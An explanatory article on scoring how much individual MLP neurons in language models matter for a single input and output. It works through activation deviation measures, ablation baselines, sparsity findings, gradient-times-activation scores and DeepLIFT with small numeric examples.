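# Scoring which neurons matter for a single input: activation statistics and output gradients

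## Neurons, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of small computing units called neurons. Suppose a language model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and answers "Austin". A per-example importance score gives every neuron a number for how much it mattered for that one input and output. A person can then sort the neurons and look at the top of the list, since there are too many to inspect by hand. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records what happens when each neuron is pushed up or down. Each neuron also produces a separate number for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a prompt of twenty tokens yields nearly nine million numbers.

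A score for how much a neuron matters on a single input can use how far the neuron's output on that input is from its usual range, and how much the model's answer changes when that output changes. Neither measure is enough by itself, because of what a neuron computes.

### What a neuron computes

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. "Neuron" here means one hidden unit of an MLP block, and its output at a given token is a single number, the activation *a*. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same sense.

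The choice of unit can affect how many units are needed to reproduce a behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that could reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs while all other units were set to an average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when made up of hidden units than when made up of coordinates of the MLP block's final output.

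The simplest kind of neuron uses the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron has a vector of input weights *u*. It multiplies *u* with the input vector *x*, entry by entry, adds up the products and applies ReLU:

a = ReLU(u · x)

With x = (2, 1) and u = (1, 1), the sum and the activation are both 3. With x = (−2, 1), the sum is −1 and the activation is 0.

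Each neuron also has an output vector *w*, which is learned in training and stays the same for every input. The neuron's contribution is *a* times *w*. If *w* = (0.5, −1), an activation of 3 contributes (1.5, −3), and an activation of 0 contributes nothing. The block adds its neurons' contributions to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every attention and MLP block adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, which are unnormalised scores for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Because *w* is fixed, the input can change how much of *w* a neuron adds to the stream, but not its direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

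Most current models replace ReLU with a gated design. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the commonest version, SwiGLU, as standard both in dense models and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, *u* and a gate vector *v*:

a = Swish(v · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

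Swish, also called SiLU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to *z* for large positive *z* and close to zero for large negative *z*, but in between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

The product can have either sign. If the gate sum v · x is 2 and the input sum u · x is −1.5, Swish gives 1.76 and the activation is −2.64, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If the gate sum is −1 and the input sum is −3, Swish gives −0.27 and the activation is 0.81, so the neuron adds a small multiple of the vector. The same gated neuron may therefore add its vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

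Negative activations are common, and some neurons have their effect through them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that the neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w.

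One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open research model, has an output vector that corresponds closely to the word "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope* that 67.7% of its activations come from a positive gate sum and a negative input sum, and these reach −5.12. But the activations that fit the word best, such as those after "once" where "again" could follow, occur when both sums are negative. Activations of this kind make up 17.34% of the total and never exceed 1.58. A list of the neuron's largest activations, positive or negative, would leave them out, so raw size is a poor guide to what a neuron does on a particular input.

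### One neuron on one example

The terms that a score needs are easiest to follow with the invented ReLU neuron above, whose activation was 3.

An example consists of a single input and the output to explain, which here are the question about Dallas and the answer "Austin". In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at each token of the input. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two tokens as two items, while *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the neuron's highest score across tokens.

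The target is the number that represents the output. In this example, we use the logit of "Austin" and assume it equals 12.0. The target could also be the log-probability of a token or the difference between two logits.

The population is the set of inputs used to establish the neuron's usual activation. If the neuron's activations on five other inputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, its population mean is 1, and its activation of 3 on the Dallas question is 2 above that mean. This example uses five inputs to keep the arithmetic simple. For *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on slightly more than 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts. A narrower population can change the deviation. If the population held only questions about state capitals, and the neuron averaged 2.8 on those, its deviation on the Dallas question would shrink from 2 to 0.2 without any change in the model.

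The gradient *g* is the rate at which the target changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly and the later layers recompute their results. If raising the activation from 3.00 to 3.01 raises the logit from 12.000 to 12.005, the gradient is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradients of all neurons.

Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, the baseline, and reruns the rest of the network. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the population mean, here 1. Suppose the logit falls from 12 to 10.8 under zero ablation and to 11.1 under mean ablation, so the measured effects are 1.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of 0.5 gives estimates of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. These differ from the measured effects because the gradient describes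 small changes and an ablation is a large one.

Ablation is the more direct test, but the gradient takes far less compute and can stand in for it for most purposes. Ablating the neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time would take 442,368 runs for a single prompt. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding* gives this computational burden as its reason for using a gradient-based estimate.

### Activity without effect, effect without activity

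The table sets the neuron from the Dallas example, A, beside two other invented neurons.

| Neuron | Activation on the example | Population mean | Gradient | Fall in target, zero ablation | Fall in target, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Neuron B has by far the largest deviation but no effect. This can happen because a neuron affects later computation only by adding *a* times *w* to the residual stream, so its gradient is the dot product of *w* and the gradient of the target with respect to the stream. For neuron A, with *w* = (0.5, −1), a stream gradient of (0.2, −0.4) gives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. On another prompt, the stream gradient might be (0.4, 0.2), which gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Neuron A could be just as active on that prompt, but a small change in its activation would not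 change the target.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) documents a similar gap in a trained model, though for a piece of an attention block rather than a neuron. The piece is strongly active on most forms of the verb "to be", but it usually has no causal importance when a personal pronoun comes before the verb. It affects the model's attention only in combination with a matching piece at an earlier token, so it can be strongly active and still have no effect if that match is missing.

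Redundancy can produce the same pattern. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model whose feed-forward units are built from logical operations. Some of these units have a readable function, including one that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. But removing the whole direction that carries the distinction from every unit in the layer at once was 148 times as damaging as removing a random direction of equal size. The model depended on the information but hardly at all on any single unit carrying it. The figure may not apply to ordinary MLP blocks, but a neuron in those blocks with almost no effect of its own may still help carry information the answer needs.

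The target depends heavily on neuron C, but neuron C does the same thing on every input, so it cannot explain why this question got "Austin" and another got "Denver". Arora and colleagues found twelve such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These neurons were always active and scored high on every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers' score multiplied each activation by a gradient, with zero as the baseline, so a constant contribution counted in full. They removed the twelve by hand, reasoning that neurons that are always active seem to carry no task-specific information. A score that compared each activation with its population mean would have ranked them lower without this manual step, to the extent that their activations were constant.

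Despite neuron B, activations are still worth examining alongside the gradient, partly because the gradient measures the effect per unit of change, not how large a change the example caused. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Extreme activations are therefore a sensible place to search, but finding which of the remaining 7.8% mattered for a particular answer requires taking the target into account.

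### Important for what, and compared with what?

"This neuron was important" has no definite meaning until someone fixes a target and a baseline.

A neuron's effect depends on the target chosen. In their work on verb agreement, Arora and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The parents" and used the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the target. If a neuron raises both logits by 0.8, perhaps because it promotes verbs in general, it has no effect on this difference but an effect of 0.8 on the logit of "are" alone. Both results are correct, since the difference concerns why the model produced the plural, while the single logit concerns why it produced a verb of this kind.

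Neuron C's importance depends on the baseline. It ranks highest in the table under zero ablation but ties for lowest under mean ablation. Zero has long been the usual baseline, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls it reasonable, although arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that, in language models, nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for a component. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5, setting it to 0 is very abnormal, and the layers after it then receive a stream unlike any they received in training.

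Experiments have given conflicting results on whether replacing activations with zero or with the mean does more harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks of a transformer and found zero more aggressive, since the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The paper also remarks that a value far outside a unit's normal distribution would probably hurt performance drastically. That may explain the conflict, because zero is a common output for many units in an image network but not necessarily for a transformer component. Neither experiment ablated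 single MLP neurons in a current language model, so the results don't settle which replacement to use there.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares zero and the mean with two alternatives, a value taken from another input and the neuron's most common value. For a question about one example, the mean is useful because it cancels whatever a neuron does on every input. But it depends on which inputs are averaged, as the narrow set of state-capital questions showed. Researchers have combined the deviation and the gradient in several formulas, none of which has become standard.

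## How unusual an activation is for its neuron

There are at least four ways to measure how far an activation lies from a neuron's usual values: the difference from the mean, the z-score, the percentile, and the activation divided by an extreme quantile. These measures can rank the same neurons very differently.

### Four measures for one neuron

Neuron A had an activation of 3 on the Dallas question and a population mean of 1. Five inputs are too few for percentiles, so suppose we have its activations on 1,000 tokens instead, with the same mean:

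| Activation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 550 | 160 | 30 | 10 |

The difference from the mean is still 2, which is exactly the amount that mean ablation removes. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which looks for neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens, writes mean ablation as a change to the residual stream *x*:

x_ablated = x + (mean − a) × w

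With *w* = (0.5, −1), ablating neuron A changes the stream by (1 − 3) × (0.5, −1) = (−1, 2). However, differences aren't comparable between neurons, because a difference of 2 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 and small for one that normally varies by 20.

The z-score corrects for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Neuron A's squared distances average 0.62, so its standard deviation is about 0.79 and its z-score is 2 / 0.79, or about 2.5.

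The percentile is the percentage of population values below the activation. Neuron A was below 3 on 960 of the 1,000 tokens, which puts the activation at the 96th percentile. Another 30 tokens tie with it, and counting those would give the 99th. Real activations have many decimal places, so ties matter little except at exactly zero. For gated neurons, which can have large effects with either sign, the 2nd percentile is as unusual as the 98th.

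The fourth measure divides the activation by a value that the neuron rarely exceeds. Neuron A's 99.5th percentile is 4, so its scaled activation is 3 / 4 = 0.75. An activation of 8 would score 2 and one of 40 would score 10, whereas both would be at the 100th percentile. A gated neuron needs two such quantiles, one for positive activations and one for negative activations. Monitor, a tool from the research lab Transluce for inspecting language models, also uses extreme quantiles.

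Estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. Gerstner and Schütze ran 20 million tokens through OLMo-7B, which gives about 200 values above a neuron's 99.999th percentile. A population of 1,000 tokens is too small to estimate that percentile.

### Where z-scores mislead

Readers tend to interpret z-scores as if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the symmetric bell curve, in which a z-score above 3.1 occurs about once in 1,000 values. Many neurons behave differently. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on most tokens and a fixed value *h* on a fraction *p* of them. Its mean is *ph* and its standard deviation is *h*√(p(1 − p)), so whenever it is active its z-score is

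z = (h − ph) / (h√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p) / p)

The value *h* cancels out, so the z-score doesn't depend on how strong the activation is. It is 31.6 for a neuron active on one token in 1,000, and 1,000 for a neuron active on one in a million. Ranking by z-score therefore puts the most rarely active neurons at the top.

Heavy tails can also make a rare activation look ordinary. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 9,899 tokens, 1 on 100 tokens and 100 on a single token. That single token raises the standard deviation to about 1, so an activation of 1 gets a z-score of just under 1. Without that token, its z-score would be about 10. Its percentile is about 99 either way.

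When a neuron's activations have two peaks, percentiles also miss unusual values between them. If a neuron outputs about −2 on half of all tokens and about 2 on the rest, an activation of 0 has a z-score of 0 and sits at the 50th percentile, even though the neuron doesn't normally produce it. Flagging it requires a density estimate, which measures how often nearby values occur. Some methods for judging whole inputs use such estimates.

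*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) measured the distributions of neurons' pre-activations, the weighted sums that go into the nonlinear function, over 100 million tokens. Most neurons had a skew (lopsidedness) of about 0 and a kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of about 3, as a Gaussian does. The exceptions were the 1–5% of neurons that had close counterparts in models trained from other random starting points. These "universal" neurons had very high skew and kurtosis because their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive. They also usually had clear interpretations, so z-scores are least reliable for some of the neurons a reader would most like to find.

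Activations are further from Gaussian than pre-activations. ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero. In a gated neuron, multiplication makes the tails heavier. For example, the product of two independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 has a kurtosis of 9.

Some of the least Gaussian neurons matter for grammar. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) converted each neuron's gate sums to z-scores and measured how far their distribution was from a standard Gaussian. The furthest distributions often had several peaks on the negative side. The researchers then zeroed only the negative gate sums of the 1% of neurons furthest from Gaussian in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on grammar tests fell, sharply in Llama and Mistral and less in Qwen.

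For comparison, Kong and colleagues did the same to the neurons closest to Gaussian, adding more of them until the model predicted ordinary text equally badly. This took 20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model, and grammar remained largely intact. A score based only on large positive values would have missed what the first group was doing.

### Resting values other than zero

A neuron's mean activation can be a poor estimate of its output when nothing relevant is present. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on 80% of tokens and 12 on the other 20%. Its mean is 4, so its deviation from the mean is −2 on most tokens, even though 2 is its usual output. The deviation on those tokens would be 0 if it were measured from the neuron's most common value.

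*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* bases an ablation method on this idea. Its working hypothesis is that a neuron has a default value and moves away from it in proportion to the features it detects. If so, replacing an activation with any constant removes information, and also adds noise that grows with the distance between the constant and the default. The paper's method, "peak ablation", therefore uses the default as the constant. It estimates the default by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one.

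Setting ablated units to their peak value gave a modest benefit. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time with no ablation. With a random half of the units ablated, accuracy was 51.3% when they were set to the peak, 49.7% when set to the mean and 48.0% when set to zero. Accuracy was far lower, at 27% or less, when they were set to values taken from random inputs. In an image model, the results for the peak, mean and zero were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, an older text model, zero did better than the peak when 90% of the units were ablated.

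The units in this experiment were coordinates inside attention blocks, and most had distributions centred on zero. A minority were centred elsewhere, and some of these had two peaks, neither at zero. This helps explain why the choice made so little difference on average, though it could still matter a lot for an individual unit.

MLP neurons in GPT-2 often have activations slightly below zero because their nonlinear function, GELU, turns negative pre-activations into small negative values. For example, it turns −1 into −0.16. The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied have negative pre-activations most of the time. This small offset from zero hardly affects a deviation of 3.

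### Different concepts at different activations

All four measures treat large and small deviations as differing only in degree. That may be wrong if a neuron's moderate activations go with one concept and its high ones with another.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in several models by recording activations on texts with known labels, such as news stories labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. One unit in Llama-3.2-3B had its typical Sci/Tech activation on stories about microprocessors. Its activation was somewhat higher on stories that mixed technology and business, such as stories about Wi-Fi subscription plans, and lower on stories that touched on sports or world affairs.

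The NeuronLens method gives each concept a range on each unit, which is the mean activation for that concept plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. To remove a concept, it sets a unit to zero only when its activation falls inside the concept's range. The researchers compared this with setting the same units to zero on every input, using the 30% of units in one late layer of Llama that were most active for the concept. Both methods lowered accuracy on the chosen news category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the units were always set to zero and by 48 points when they were set to zero only within the range. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the units were always set to zero and to 8.0 with NeuronLens.

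A loss of 48 points on the other categories means the ranges still overlap a good deal. Some of the improvement also comes from changing fewer activations, which usually does less damage. A fairer comparison would zero an equal number of activations chosen at random from the same units.

Haider and colleagues also report that activations for a single concept are close to Gaussian. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that a whole layer passes on, and each coordinate sums contributions from many MLP neurons and attention heads. Sums of many small terms tend towards a bell curve, so this result can be consistent with the findings on skewed neurons. Their main test also accepts a distribution if its cumulative percentages stay within 10 points of a Gaussian's, so it could pass a unit whose top 1% of values were far more extreme than a Gaussian's. The results support thinking in ranges,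 but they don't show that z-scores are safe to use for MLP neurons.

### Which inputs to compare with

Gurnee and colleagues describe a GPT-2 neuron that is active in medical texts, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, and inactive elsewhere. Its activation on a question about insulin would be extreme compared with general web text but ordinary compared with PubMed abstracts. Comparing it with web text helps explain why the model gave a medical answer, while comparing it with PubMed abstracts is better for finding out why the model gave that particular medical answer. They also found neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text. A fair comparison for these neurons would use tokens at similar positions.

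A population can also consist of whole texts instead of tokens. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) defines a neuron's activation on a string as its average over the string's tokens. If a neuron outputs 10 on one token of a twenty-token sentence and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5. That average can be meaningfully compared with other sentence averages, but it would look tiny next to single-token activations.

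The same paper leaves the first token out of its ablations because that position is an attention sink, where attention heads direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Activations at the first token can differ greatly from those at other positions, so including first tokens in the population could inflate a standard deviation, as the single activation of 100 did above.

The population also barely contains some kinds of text. Shortly after Goodfire published its neuron study in November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results rested on. testingthewaters reports no experiments but would like to see the methods tried on other kinds of input, including gibberish, rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The question matters particularly for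 deviation scores because, on gibberish, a large share of neurons might be far outside their usual ranges at once, and the deviation would then do little to single out any of them.

### Largest in the layer or extreme for the neuron

A claim that a neuron was "among the most active" can mean that its activation was large compared with those of other neurons in its layer at the same token, or compared with its own activations on other tokens.

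Neuron C from the earlier table outputs 5 on every input. If most neurons in its layer stay between −1 and 1, its activation is always near the top of the layer, even though 5 is normal for it. Another neuron might normally stay between −0.05 and 0.05 and reach 0.8 on the Dallas question. This would be its highest activation ever, but many neurons in the layer could exceed it. An activation's rank within the layer matches its rank among the neuron's own activations on other inputs only if all the neurons vary on a similar scale. "Percentile" can refer to either rank, and Gurnee and colleagues use it for a third, which compares a neuron's skew or kurtosis with those of other neurons in the layer.

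Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B involves both comparisons. In each layer, a router picks a few small MLP blocks, called experts, for each token, and a shared expert also processes every token. Tigges and colleagues ranked the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons by activation strength within each layer at each token. They kept the strongest 320, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged, which produced the 2.9% rise in loss mentioned earlier.

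Their other main finding is that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations that are extreme within its own range, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Neither result implies the other. A neuron like C would be kept at every cutoff within its layer without ever reaching its own extremes. But together the results suggest that strong activations matter more than weak ones, whether strength is measured against the layer or the neuron's own range, at least in this model.

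The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many tokens, so it may not reflect the effect on any one of them. If a model's loss were 2 nats per token, the rise would be 0.058 nats. That could mean slight damage everywhere, or a rise of 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the others. Someone trying to explain one answer needs to know whether that answer was among the damaged ones.

At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of them dense (with no separate experts) and six mixture-of-experts. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, this study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to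 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The count went up in the other families too, though by less:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
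| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Once the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. The arithmetic fits a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons per layer, all of which the rule keeps, since 820 out of 4,596 is 18%. When the shared expert's neurons had to compete with the rest in the ranking, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. So the model is still sparser than any of the Gemma models, but less so than the original figure suggests.

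The way a router sorts tokens also affects how selective neurons look. In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only when the population was limited to tokens the router had sent to that expert. When the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting rather than the neurons. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

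*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the share falls with size, using a different rule. That rule keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. With activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and a fraction of 0.9, it keeps the first three, because 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 out of 10. The number kept can therefore differ from token to token.

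The researchers looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy on question-answering and similar tests. This share tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, but it varied substantially across tasks.

A falling share helps engineers who want to skip unnecessary computation. But the count matters to someone who wants to read through the important neurons, and 286,000 per token is far too many.

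But that count comes from a demanding test, in which the model must still predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. A single behavior can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control the choice between singular and plural verbs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports groups of nine neurons for the plural ending "-s" and for "there is" versus "there are", and a group of seven for copying text from earlier in the prompt. The tests made it easier for such small groups to succeed, because they also kept a set of "always on" neurons in place and used only prompts on which the group had already proved necessary and sufficient. Even so, activation size alone would not pick out groups this small.

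## How strongly the output depends on a neuron

Activation size doesn't measure how much the answer depends on a neuron. The simplest score that uses both the activation *a* and the gradient *g* is their product, which estimates how zero ablation would change the target. The estimate is often close, but it can be several times too large, or zero for neurons that the answer depends on.

### Activation times gradient

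Let *y(a)* be the target as a function of one neuron's activation, while everything before that neuron stays the same. Close to the actual activation, this function is nearly a straight line with slope *g*, so a small change *d* in the activation changes the target by about d × g. Zero ablation is a change of −a, which gives

y(0) ≈ y(a) − a × g

The fall in the target, y(a) − y(0), is therefore about a × g. For neuron A, this product gave the earlier estimate of 1.5, while the measured fall was 1.2.

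The gap of 0.3 arises because the slope changes as the activation moves. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the gap grows with the square of the distance. Mean ablation moves neuron A by 2 instead of 3, so the gap should shrink to about 0.3 × 4/9 = 0.13, and the measured gap was 0.1. The estimate is least reliable for large activations, which are often the ones a reader wants to know about. With any other baseline *b*, such as the population mean, the estimate becomes (a − b) × g.

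The sign of the product also separates neurons that support an answer from neurons that oppose it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that activation alone can't do this for ReLU neurons, because their activations are never negative. A gated neuron with an activation of −2.64 and a gradient of −0.5 scores +1.32. Raising its activation would lower the target, but the activation is negative, so the neuron supports the answer. A negative score predicts that the target would rise if the neuron were ablated.

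Dhamdhere and colleagues call this score "gradient*activation". Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call it ActGrad in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. When the baseline is the neuron's activation on a second prompt, the score is usually called attribution patching.

### Which target to differentiate

A logit is the simplest target. The log-probability of a token also depends on every other logit, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Let *g_j* be the gradient of token *j*'s logit with respect to the neuron, and *p_j* the token's probability. The gradient of the log-probability of token *t* is then

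g_t − Σ p_j g_j = (1 − p_t) × (g_t − m)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *m* is the average gradient of the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities.

Subtracting *m* removes any effect the neuron has equally on all the candidates, as taking the difference between two logits does. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount scores zero, which is correct because it doesn't change any probability.

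The factor (1 − p_t) shrinks every neuron's gradient as the model becomes certain. Suppose neuron A raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.5 per unit of activation and affects no other logit:

| Probability of "Austin" | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the log-probability | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
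| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The factor is the same for all neurons within one example, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it does change which neurons pass a fixed cutoff, and it distorts averages over examples because uncertain examples dominate them.

It also makes the estimate less accurate. At a probability of 0.999, the estimated fall in the log-probability under zero ablation is 3 × 0.0005 = 0.0015. But if the logit of "Austin" really falls by 1.5, the probability drops to 0.9955 and the log-probability falls by 0.0035, more than twice the estimate.

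The training loss is a third option. For a language model, it is usually the negative log-probability of the correct token, so computing it requires a label. When the model's answer is correct, the loss gives the same scores as the log-probability with the signs reversed, and they also shrink toward zero as the model becomes more confident. When the answer is wrong, the scores don't shrink this way. If the correct token is "Austin" but the model gives it a probability of 0.05 and "Houston" 0.9, the factor is 0.95, and *m* comes mostly from "Houston". The scores then mainly describe how each neuron affected the choice between the two cities. This is useful for studying errors, but explaining an answer the model gave doesn't require a label.

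Probabilities are also a poor target because an input can add more to the logit yet get less credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which the sum of two inputs goes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the output is almost 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1 and each gets 0.25, although the first input now adds twice as much to the logit. The paper recommends scoring logits and subtracting each neuron's mean contribution to all classes. This resembles subtracting *m*, except that every class counts equally. In a language model, most of that mean would come from tokens that were never plausible answers.

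Some studies combine several logits into one target. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers another of the five by 1 has no effect on this sum, so the target can miss neurons that affect which of the leading candidates ranks highest. Melander and colleagues also offer the entropy of the output distribution as a target, which measures how undecided the model is. Scores for this target reflect a neuron's effect on the model's uncertainty, whatever answer the model gives.

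### Two ways the estimate fails

Suppose the rest of the network computes *y* = ReLU(a − 1) and the neuron's activation *a* is 1.2. Then *y* is 0.2 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. Setting the activation to 0 reduces *y* to 0, a fall of 0.2. The score is six times the actual change because it applies the slope all the way down to 0, although that slope holds only above 1. This error is called overshoot.

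The score also jumps at the threshold, from 0 at an activation of 0.99 to 1.01 at an activation of 1.01, although *y* differs by just 0.01. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje saw a similar jump when they multiplied inputs, rather than neurons, by their gradients in a network they had trained to detect binding sites for two proteins in simulated DNA. The scores rose abruptly once a stretch of DNA matched a protein's binding pattern well enough, then barely differed between good and excellent matches. As a result, some weak matches scored far too high.

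The opposite failure is saturation. If *y* = min(*a*, 1) and the activation *a* is 2, a small change in *a* does not affect *y*, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Yet zero ablation lowers *y* from 1 to 0.

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss saturation as well. Take two neurons with activations a1 = a2 = 1 and the target

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a1 − a2)

The expression inside the ReLU is −1, so *y* is 1 and both gradients are 0. Removing either neuron alone raises that expression to 0 and leaves *y* at 1. Removing both raises it to 1, and *y* drops to 0. The score agrees with single-neuron ablation here, but neither shows that *y* depends on the pair.

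### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, replaces gradients with ratios of differences. It runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a reference input such as a black image, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the runs. For a nonlinear function with one input, the Rescale rule divides the difference in the output by the difference in the input. This ratio is called the multiplier. Multipliers follow the same chain rule as gradients, so one backward pass scores every neuron.

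In the overshoot example, let the neuron's reference activation be 0. The input to the ReLU goes from −1 to 0.2, a difference of 1.2, and its output goes from 0 to 0.2. The multiplier is 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6, and the neuron's score is 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.2, which is correct.

With two saturated neurons and references of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each neuron accounts for −1 of the change in input, so each changes the ReLU's output by −0.5 and raises *y* by 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both neurons.

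The Rescale rule still fails when positive and negative effects cancel. The smaller of two activations can be written as a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2). With activations of 5 and 3, the Rescale rule gives the first neuron 5 − 5 = 0 and the second 3, although both have to be high for the minimum to be high. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of the ReLU's input separately. It measures the effect of the positive part, +5, both with and without the negative part, −3, and averages the two:

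½ × (5 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 3.5

The same calculation for the negative part gives ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 5) = −1.5. The first neuron's score becomes 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the second's is also 1.5.

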